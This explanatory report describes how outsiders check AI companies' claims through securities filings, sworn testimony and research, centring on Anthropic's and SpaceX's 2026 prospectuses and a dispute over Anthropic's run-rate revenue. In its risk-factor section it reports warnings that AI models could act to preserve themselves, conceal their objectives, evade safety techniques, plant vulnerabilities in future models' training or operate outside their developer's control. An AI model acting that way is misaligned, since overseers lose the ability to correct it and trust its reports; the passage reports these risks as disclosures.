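# How Outsiders Check AI Companies' Claims Through Financial Filings, Sworn Testimony and Published Research

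## What outsiders cannot see, and how they can find out

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make public statements about how much money they earn, what their models can do, how carefully they test those models and what data they train them on. The companies hold most of the evidence for these statements, so outsiders who want to check them have to rely on disclosure channels, the ways information inside a company reaches people outside it. The main channels are filings required by securities law, testimony and documents from lawsuits and government inquiries, and research published by the companies or independent testers.

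These channels differ a lot in strength. For example, a company usually risks far more by making a false claim in a stock market filing than by making the same claim in a blog post. The most important companies here are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok) and Google's parent company, Alphabet (Gemini).

### Four kinds of claim

On their own, outsiders can see very little of a private company's finances beyond its price list, job adverts and announcements. Revenue figures tend to be second-hand. National Technology News' *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030* attributes its figure of $13 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue to one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. The figure may well be right, but readers could not tell what had been counted as revenue. A business partner's filings sometimes reveal more. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)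 reported that a May 2026 filing by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, disclosed a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to supply Anthropic with computing power. Over a full year, that would cost Anthropic, which was then still private, $15 billion.

Claims about capabilities are easier to test, at least for a model on sale. Anyone with an account can give the model a set of problems and count the right answers. The developer's own score may be higher, and an account does not show how many attempts the model had at each question, which tools it could use, or whether the questions had leaked into its training data. Customers also cannot test a model that the company keeps for internal use.

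Claims about safety practices are mostly about what people at the company did, and using the product reveals little about that. A tester may find that a model refuses to help with a chemical weapon, or that it stops refusing after some coaxing. The tester cannot tell from this whether the company ran all the tests it had promised, how much time its staff had to run them, or whether a manager overruled a warning.

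Training data is probably the hardest of the four to check. An author can prompt a model to see if it reproduces passages from her book, and a website owner can search server logs for visits from AI companies' web crawlers. Neither method produces a full list of the training data, and a model may have been trained on a book even if it doesn't reproduce passages from it. Companies voluntarily disclose little about their training data, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found them as opaque about it as in earlier years.

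### Explanation, questioning and consequences

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which can be a person or a body such as a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than openness, which is what people often mean by "accountability". Bovens had European officials in mind, but his definition also fits companies fairly well.

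Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some would call a relationship accountable once there is reporting and debate. Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, an actor is only handing out information. He requires only the possibility, not an actual punishment. He also counts informal penalties, such as a ruined reputation, and penalties imposed by someone other than the forum. A national audit office, for instance, can expose waste but usually has to leave enforcement to parliament. Journalists who write about AI companies are in much the same position. They cannot fine OpenAI, but regulators and investors may act on what they report.

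Publication by itself gives outsiders only the company's explanation. Suppose a company announces on its website that a new model passed its safety tests. A reader might want to know which tests the company ran and whether it dropped any that the model had failed, but the company can ignore the question. If the announcement left out something important, there may be no one with both the evidence and the power to act on it. Bovens likewise argues that government openness gives a forum material to work with but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it.

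His standard is stricter than that. He does not count information that an actor broadcasts to the general public, on terms it chooses, as giving an account, so many corporate blog posts would fail at this first step. But he does accept obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits, so a company that binds itself to answer an outside examiner could still qualify.

### How the channels compare

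Four terms come up often below. GAAP revenue is revenue counted under the standard US accounting rules ("generally accepted accounting principles"), which broadly let a company count a sale only as it delivers what the customer bought. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions. A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath, outside the courtroom and usually before trial, with a recording and a transcript. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, which the developer usually publishes when it releases the model.

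The table compares the channels on the same questions. The SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) regulates US securities markets, and a subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents.

| Channel | Who compels the statement? | What happens if it is false? | Who gets to see it? | Can anyone outside check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Securities law, through the SEC | Investors can sue, the SEC can seek penalties, and prosecutors can charge deliberate fraud | Everyone, once the filing is public | Independent auditors check the annual accounts, but not most claims about technology |
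| Sworn testimony | A court, or a legislature with subpoena power | A witness who knowingly lies risks prosecution for perjury | The parties; the public sees what comes out in open court or in unsealed records | Opposing lawyers can question the witness and compare the answers with documents |
| Internal documents | A court through discovery, or a government body by subpoena | Courts can punish a party that forges, hides or destroys them | The lawyers first; the public sees only what becomes an exhibit or a published record | The other side can question the people who wrote them |
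| System cards and company research | Mostly nobody, though some laws now require parts of it | Chiefly damage to reputation, unless the statement also breaks a law | Everyone | In part: outsiders can repeat some tests on the released model |
| Outside evaluations | Usually nobody; the company agrees to give access | The evaluator's reputation suffers, and it may lose future access | Whoever the agreement allows | The evaluator checks the company; others can check the evaluator only if it publishes its methods |

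The SEC notes that the quarterly reports of listed companies contain unaudited accounts. The annual accounts are audited, but the auditors do not test whether a model performs as described. Internal company documents gathered for a lawsuit are unusually candid because employees wrote them for one another, but lawyers select which ones a jury sees, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read the rest.

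How strictly companies are held to their claims also depends on the subject. Securities law exists to protect investors, so it is strictest about money. Lawsuits cover only what the parties dispute. Claims about safety testing appear mostly in system cards, where a misleading statement carries the weakest penalty.

### Private and listed companies

How much a company must disclose about its finances depends heavily on whether it is private or listed. A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, where the public can buy them, while a private company sells its shares to a narrower group. US law requires every sale of securities to be registered with the SEC or to qualify for an exemption, and registered offerings carry stricter disclosure duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Markets* (2024).

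A company that registers an offering must give investors a prospectus with audited financial statements. A company that sells shares privately may have to file only a short notice, or nothing at all, and the SEC warns investors that reliable information about such companies may be scarce. The antifraud provisions of securities law still prohibit private companies from lying to investors. *Preserving and Promoting the Private Company Ecosystem*, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, makes this point in defence of private markets. Large private investors can also bargain for information, but the public cannot.

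A private company can grow very large, and give stock to thousands of employees, without publishing accounts. A company with more than $10 million in assets must start reporting once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests for experienced or wealthy investors. But it can leave out of that count employees who received their shares as pay under an exempt plan, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024).

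Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the SEC. It must then file annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and, often within four business days, notices of certain events (Form 8-K). The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the financial information in the annual and quarterly reports. The SEC's examples of events that require prompt notice are corporate ones, such as an acquisition, a major contract or a director's departure, and none concerns how a product behaves.

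In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026). By 8 August the agency had received more than 170,000 original comment letters, and 99.5% of them opposed the idea, according to a professor's count reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

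By December 2026 two of the three best-known AI start-ups had become publicly listed. SpaceX bought xAI in February and began trading on 12 June, after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, raised $75 billion, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reported. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, considered SpaceX's S-1 filing the clearest picture yet of xAI's finances. But the filing's headline loss for 2025, $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion, covered the whole group, which by then included the former Twitter as well as xAI.

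Anthropic followed in November. The SEC declared its registration effective on 18 November. That day, the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, called the offering the biggest IPO ever.

OpenAI is still private. It sent the SEC confidential paperwork in June and announced it, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). SEC staff can question a confidential draft, but outsiders cannot see its numbers. SpaceX's draft stayed confidential for seven weeks, from 1 April to 20 May. OpenAI's will probably stay confidential for much longer. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports, citing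 the *Financial Times*, that the company has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April that OpenAI already measured revenue as a listed company would have to, but outsiders cannot check this until the company files publicly.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have filed accounts as listed companies for many years, but these may not give outsiders a clear view of the AI business because they cover whole groups, including advertising, cloud computing or online shopping as well as AI models.

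### Who asks, and what they want to know

Investors want to know whether revenue is real, whether it will last and how fast the company is losing money. They can refuse to buy shares, even in a private company, and that refusal is a consequence in Bovens's sense. OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December, Kitson reported, weak interest had pushed the targets down to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and critics were complaining about OpenAI's "ambiguous annualised figures". Annualised or run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, and each company chooses its own definition. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by 70% in the third quarter. Outsiders cannot check that percentage without the starting figure and OpenAI's definition.

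Journalists want to know what a company tells its backers but not the public. They cannot compel an answer, so they depend on leaks, and on filings and court records when those exist. Plaintiffs can compel answers, but only on matters relevant to their case. For example, a novelist suing over copyright wants to know which books were in the training data, while a family suing over a death wants to know what the company knew about the danger and when. Even a well-funded plaintiff can lose for reasons unrelated to the underlying facts. Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had filed it too late.

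Legislators ask whether companies keep their promises and whether existing law is adequate. They can summon executives and write laws that require new disclosures. Researchers need details such as the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the version of the model to repeat a test, but they can seldom force companies to provide them.

Campaigners generally want to compare a company's conduct with its public commitments. At a listed company, they can use a shareholder proposal, which lets someone who owns enough stock put a request, such as one for a report on AI risks, to a vote of all the shareholders. That tool is now in doubt because the SEC moved in September 2026 to scrap its rules on such proposals, as Beyoud (2026) reported in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*.

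## What companies must tell investors

Anthropic's registration statement, or S-1, is a good example to follow because it went through the SEC's whole process between June and November 2026.

### From confidential draft to public company

Companies usually begin the process in private. In 2012 Congress let smaller companies submit a draft S-1 confidentially, and in 2017 SEC staff extended the option to companies of every size. This lets a company answer the regulator's questions, or abandon the offering, before competitors see its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft. The announcement contained little else because the SEC rule that permits such notices limits them to bare facts.

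SEC staff then read the draft and reply with a comment letter, usually within about a month. They might ask the company to define a growth metric or explain when it counts a sale as revenue. The company answers in writing and revises the draft, often several times. The staff check whether the document makes sense and covers what the rules require, but they do not call customers or test products. The SEC publishes the letters and replies at least 20 business days after the review ends, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Outsiders can then see what the company had first left vague.

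Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft in late September and reported the main figures, which *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) summarised. For the next four weeks, outsiders had to rely on one news agency's reading of a document that Anthropic could still change.

A company must publish its S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the "road show", in which executives pitch the shares to large investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still blank, and then filed a series of amendments. A first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's first amendment, filed on 2 November, updated the accounts to include the third quarter.

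Some critics had accused Anthropic of hiding that quarter. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unrealistic because the company had had only 26 days to prepare the figures. He expected them in the next amendment. Anthropic could not have left them out for much longer anyway, because accounts in an IPO prospectus go stale after about 135 days, and the figures to 30 June would have expired about a week before the shares went on sale.

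A company cannot sell shares until its registration statement takes effect, which by law happens 20 days after filing. In practice, companies postpone that date with a standard sentence on the cover, as Anthropic did, and ask the SEC to set a time once its staff have no more questions. The day before Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November, the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a range of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. Anthropic sold more shares than that, at a higher price.

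When the SEC declares a registration statement "effective", it is not vouching for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Every prospectus carries a similar notice. The SEC relies on auditors, and on the company's fear of lawsuits, to keep the document accurate.

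After listing, the company files the annual, quarterly and event-driven reports described earlier. Anthropic's prospectus covers the period to 30 September, so its next full accounts should come in its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027. A newly listed company does not have to include management's assessment of its internal financial controls in that first report, though the assessment would be useful.

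### Materiality, auditors and lawsuits

Most of these duties apply only to material facts, those important enough that a reasonable investor would consider them in deciding whether to buy or sell. Under a test the US Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. For events that may never happen, courts follow a 1988 ruling and weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company, so a small chance of a disaster can be material.

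A handful of incidents can be material too. In 2011 the Court let investors sue a drug maker that had not disclosed reports of users losing their sense of smell after taking its cold remedy. The company had argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. An AI company would probably have trouble arguing that a serious failure of its model was immaterial just because it was rare. But materiality always depends on what matters to investors, so even a grave harm to strangers can be immaterial if it never costs the company anything.

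Auditors test samples of transactions, read major contracts and confirm bank balances before giving an opinion on whether the annual accounts in an S-1 are fair and free of material error. They give no such opinion on the risk factors. Rijo notes that Anthropic's figures to September 2026 were unaudited, so investors had an auditor's opinion on 2025, when the business was fairly small, but not on the first nine months of 2026, when it grew enormously.

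Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the harshest rule for a company. If the S-1 contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the rules required, people who bought the shares can sue. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company has almost no defence. Directors, the executives who signed the S-1 and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they show that they investigated properly. The auditors are liable too, for the accounts they audited. Anthropic's 22 underwriters therefore had a financial reason to check what it told investors.

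Under Section 11, buyers can recover at most the difference between the offer price and what the shares are later worth. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus contained a falsehood and its shares fell from $83 to $50. The maximum claim on 980 million shares would be about $32 billion. Anthropic could reduce it by proving that something else caused some or all of the fall. Buyers must show that their shares came from the registered offering, which gets harder once insiders sell other shares on the same exchange.

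Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud, applies much more broadly, to any misleading statement of material fact connected with buying or selling securities, including one that a private company makes in a blog post or an interview. But it is harder to use, because investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

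In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements to sue over pure silence. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. An AI company that never mentions its safety tests may therefore run less risk under the rule than one that describes the tests but leaves out a failure. Vague language is also safer than precise language, because courts treat boasts such as "we take safety seriously" as too general for an investor to rely on.

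Since 1995 a statutory "safe harbour" has stopped investors from suing a listed company over most forecasts that it labels as forecasts and accompanies with meaningful warnings. The safe harbour does not bind the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings, so neither Anthropic nor SpaceX could use it for its prospectus. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still includes a cautionary section on forecasts, which may help in court because judges have developed a similar doctrine that has no exception for IPOs. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbour when it predicts, for example, how soon its models will be able to run its research.

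### What outsiders learned about Anthropic

Anthropic had a net loss of about $42 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters's account of the draft. About $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge related to financing that investors could later convert into shares. As the company's estimated value rose, so did the estimated value of what it owed those investors. Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss, even though it hadn't paid out any cash.

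The operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. This is a much better guide to how the business was doing. It also fits Dina's other figures, which show operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure.

The published S-1 had an even wider gap between net loss and operating loss. For the first half of 2026, Rijo reports a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of only $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to the same revaluation and considers the notes behind it to have effectively converted into shares already. If he's right, charges of this size should not recur.

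Outsiders also learned how vulnerable Anthropic is to losing customers. According to Reuters, two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the public version of the filing, that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered.

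Anthropic's own promises to its suppliers are far larger, but news reports disagree widely on the total. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and Kahn's article gave different figures, though both covered the same document on the same day. The total kept rising after publication and had reached $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

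| Total | Version of the filing | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $518bn | Confidential draft | A decade of spending with six partners, including $161.2bn of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom | Dina |
| At least $475bn | 26 October | Cloud computing purchases only | Kahn |
| $542bn to $567bn | 26 October | $417bn of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
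| Up to $750bn | 26 October | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Roughly $800bn | 26 October | Compute commitments as a whole | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4bn | 2 November | Purchases and leases, including deals signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| $900.9bn | 10 November | Purchases and leases, with payments running to 2045 | EconoTimes |

Leases seem to be one of two causes of the gap between $518 billion and $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These commitments are easy to miss because a lease stays off the balance sheet until the tenant can use what it has leased. Adding them to Kahn's $475 billion of cloud purchases gives $796 billion, which is probably the source of the roughly $800 billion figure.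 The $518 billion figure included only about half as much in leases.

The other cause is that Anthropic kept signing deals. Its agreements with SpaceX and xAI were worth up to $84.5 billion in the draft and up to $120.5 billion in the published version. Its commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion a week later.

Anthropic may not have to pay any of these totals in full. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion either could not be cancelled or would be owed regardless of how much computing Anthropic used. Anthropic could cancel some of the rest, including most of the xAI capacity. The most immediate part is the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $900.9 billion figure comes from the unaudited part of the filing.

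The S-1 also shows that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the choice of the remaining directors. Each ordinary share has one vote, so public investors could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

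Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave. Public shareholders are therefore a weak forum in Bovens's sense. They can sell their shares or sue over a false prospectus but cannot replace management.

### Ninety-four pages of risk factors

SEC rules require a company to list the material factors that make its shares risky, and to add a summary of up to two pages if the list runs past 15 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list took up about 94 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

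Much of this is what any software company would write about competition and regulation. But Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It warned that highly autonomous systems might act harmfully at scale with no human involved, either because they are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or to preserve themselves. It added that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

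The more informative passages are about Anthropic's own laboratory, where its models write much of the company's code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that these models, if misaligned, could undermine that work, plant vulnerabilities in its systems or in the training of future models, or operate outside its control. It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

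If Anthropic gets worse at measuring alignment, good results from its own published safety tests will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Outsiders can also learn from comparing versions of a filing. On 2 November, a week after the filing was published, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI is greatly speeding up the development of AI. Rijo reports that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models. The warning is one of the clearest examples of how outsiders benefit when an IPO forces a company to keep its disclosures current.

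Mowshowitz still thinks the filing downplays the danger "quite a lot". He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible while claiming a grand mission. He also points out that the business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. An investor could see closing the loop as a commercial opportunity, but many safety researchers fear it more than any other development.

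Public statements by Anthropic's own people give his criticism some support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes. In September, while lawyers were still working on the prospectus, an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). It is accurate to tell investors that a technology "could pose" existential risks, but the same wording would be accurate if the odds were one in a million, so investors can't judge the size of the risk from it.

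Long risk warnings may mainly protect the company. An investor who loses money has a weak case if the prospectus described what went wrong, so lawyers have a strong reason to add risks and little reason to rank them by likelihood. Readers then have to find the few informative sentences among tens of thousands of words. Chakravorti (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic listed its own candour as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

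But a warning does not protect a company that already knows about the problem. US appeals judges have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over risk factors that described a privacy failure as a possibility when, according to the investors, it had already happened. Companies have adapted. SpaceX opens its risk factors with a notice that any past events in them are only examples, and that it makes no representation about whether the listed risks have already occurred. It's unclear how much that notice would help in court, but it means that readers of SpaceX's prospectus cannot treat the word "may" as evidence that something has not happened yet.

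### SpaceX's account of xAI

SpaceX's amended prospectus of 1 June 2026 splits the group's 2025 results into three segments. The connectivity segment, which is mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.42 billion. The space segment lost $657 million. The AI segment lost $6.36 billion, which turned what would have been a group operating profit into a loss of $2.59 billion.

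| SpaceX's AI segment | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $1.56bn | $6.36bn | $2.47bn |
| Capital spending | $5.63bn | $12.73bn | $7.72bn |
| Share of the group's capital spending | 50% | 61% | 76% |

These figures come from tables that SpaceX labels unaudited, and they cover more than xAI because the AI segment includes X, formerly Twitter. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter. The newsletter theinnovationattorney noted that SpaceX gave no separate figures for Grok subscriptions or for xAI's sales to software developers, and did not disclose how much of its computing capacity was in use. The newsletter called the segment "a financial black box", which seems fair for revenue but too harsh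 for costs.

SpaceX's safety disclosures about Grok are more concrete than Anthropic's. The company told investors that its "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode bring heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation and possibly nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. It disclosed that authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content involving children. It also faced lawsuits over such allegations, including proposed class actions, and had already lost access to some markets because of regulatory inquiries.

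SpaceX told investors about two specific inquiries. The Irish Data Protection Commission opened a large-scale inquiry in February 2026 into how Grok on X processes Europeans' personal data, including children's. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission was asking SpaceX's AI business and other companies how they had evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Named inquiries are probably more useful than general warnings to someone checking a company's conduct, because that person can contact the agencies and eventually read their findings.

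But SpaceX described all this mainly as a source of legal costs and damage to its reputation. It warned, for instance, that new laws could force it to restrict its "less constrained modes", which would hurt the AI segment's results. The filing includes very little about what SpaceX did to test these modes before release.

Investors have even less power over SpaceX's management than over Anthropic's. Elon Musk controls the company through Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board. Musk can vote about 1.3 billion restricted shares before he has earned them. To earn most of them, he has to meet a series of market-value targets and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

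### What the rules leave out

The SEC's disclosure rules have specific items on executive pay, legal proceedings and many other subjects, but none on how an AI model behaves. A company has to disclose its safety test results or a list of its training data only if they are material to investors, or if leaving them out would make something else in the filing misleading. A prospectus may mention a copyright lawsuit over training data because the suit could be expensive, but it will not list the books that the model learned from.

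Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues that Anthropic's prospectus described catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned people losing skills as a result. His register also includes the cases of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labeled traumatic content.

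The Dutch case has nothing to do with Anthropic's products, so it would be odd to blame the company's prospectus for omitting it. He is more convincing on the broader point that a prospectus is for people who might lose money on the shares, so a company may not have to mention serious harm to someone who never bought any.

Anthropic has one wider duty because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically to shareholders on how they have served the people their conduct affects. But Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results.

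The SEC spent most of 2025 and 2026 trying to reduce what companies must disclose, and did not fill these gaps. Besides its plan for half-yearly reports, it proposed in May 2026 to let more than 80% of listed companies disclose less, depending on their size, and to let newly listed companies raise more money with shorter paperwork. In September, alongside its plan to scrap the shareholder-proposal rules, it moved to drop the "glossy" annual report that companies send to shareholders, according to Beyoud. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that in November the SEC proposed that companies reveal the pay of fewer executives and fewer of their perks. Proposals do not bind anyone until the SEC adopts them, and in mid-October it was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda, according to Ouseph's *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure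 Ready?* (2026).

Two smaller changes took effect in 2025 without a new rule. In March, SEC staff began letting companies submit confidential drafts for more kinds of offering. In September, the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up an offering because the company's charter or bylaws require investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. Delaware changed its company law the same year, and lawyers generally read the change as barring such clauses, which would protect investors in Anthropic, a Delaware company. Where the clauses are lawful, they could leave outsiders with much less evidence, because arbitration is usually private, while a Section 11 case in court can produce public evidence about what a company knew when it wrote its prospectus.

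## Checking a revenue figure: a worked example

In early March 2026, two Anthropic executives gave revenue figures that seemed impossible to reconcile. Dario Amodei put the company's run-rate revenue at $19 billion. Within a week, Krishna Rao, the finance chief, told a federal court that revenue was more than $5 billion "to date". Critics concluded that Anthropic was inflating the larger number. Nobody outside the company could check this at the time, but outsiders can now compare both figures with the accounts in the company's S-1.

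### What the finance chief told the court

Rao gave his figure in a court declaration, a written statement made under penalty of perjury. Anthropic had sued on 9 March to stop the Pentagon from putting it on a national security blacklist after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Most of the declaration was about harm, including Rao's estimate that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

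The $5 billion comes from a passage in which Rao argued that Anthropic could not survive without outside money, and that the blacklisting might scare investors away. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes the passage at length. Rao wrote that Anthropic had spent over $10 billion on training and running its models and, despite substantial revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date", had needed more than $60 billion from investors. He did not name an accounting standard in that passage, or give any end date other than "to date".

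### How a run rate gets so large

The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a definition of Anthropic's run rate from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service. Kwok attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter":

run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription sales)

Usage sales come from customers who pay according to how much work the model does. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so both halves of the formula scale recent sales up to about a year's worth.

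A hypothetical firm began selling in September. Its monthly revenue was $2 million, then $3 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $12 million in February, for a total of $35 million. Of February's revenue, $10 million came from usage and $2 million from subscriptions. The run rate at the end of February is therefore 13 × $10 million + 12 × $2 million, or $154 million. Both figures are correct, even though the run rate is more than four times the firm's total revenue to date.

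The same thing happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. Usage made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. If the share was similar in March, a run rate of $19 billion meant about $1.15 billion of usage sales in the previous 28 days and $330 million a month from subscriptions. The $19 billion would then have been projected from roughly $1.5 billion of actual sales.

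A run rate is useful for a company growing this fast, because last year's revenue badly understates its current size. But it assumes customers will keep spending at the same pace for a year, and a busy few weeks can inflate it. The company also decides when to announce it. In another post, Willison noticed that Anthropic regularly included the figure in announcements of funding rounds and other deals.

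### The case against Anthropic

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and fierce critic of the AI industry, thought the sworn figure showed that the run rates were misleading. In *The Beginning Of History*, he collected the run rates that Anthropic and the press had published since January 2025. He divided each by 12 to get a month's revenue, used that for the period around the announcement, and filled four gaps with deliberately low estimates. His total for January 2025 to early March 2026 was $6.66 billion.

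This was already more than $5 billion, without counting anything Anthropic had earned before 2025. Zitron inferred that the run rates were too high or that Anthropic was using an unusual formula. He was especially sure about 2025. The press had reported revenue of $4.5 billion, but his sum came to $3.642 billion, and he wrote that there wasn't "a chance in Hell" the higher figure was right.

His arithmetic, or at least his presentation of it, contains a mistake. He lists $4.837 billion from published run rates and four estimates that total $1.212 billion. Together these make $6.05 billion, not $6.66 billion. The smaller total would still have left him with a puzzle.

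flyingpenguin's *Where’s Ed* (2026), a blog post that supported him, put the overstatement at 25% to 35%. It calculated that the run rates from December to early March implied $4.25 billion of revenue on their own. That would leave less than $750 million for the whole of Anthropic's earlier history, which the blogger rightly considered impossible. He wondered whether Anthropic was annualising its best week, or even its best day.

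All these calculations assume that Rao counted revenue up to 9 March. Anthropic's side replied that he had not. According to a Breakingviews passage quoted in a forum thread started by latinodev, a person familiar with the matter said the $5 billion was GAAP revenue from 2023 through December 2025. If so, Rao's total left out the ten weeks when Anthropic grew fastest.

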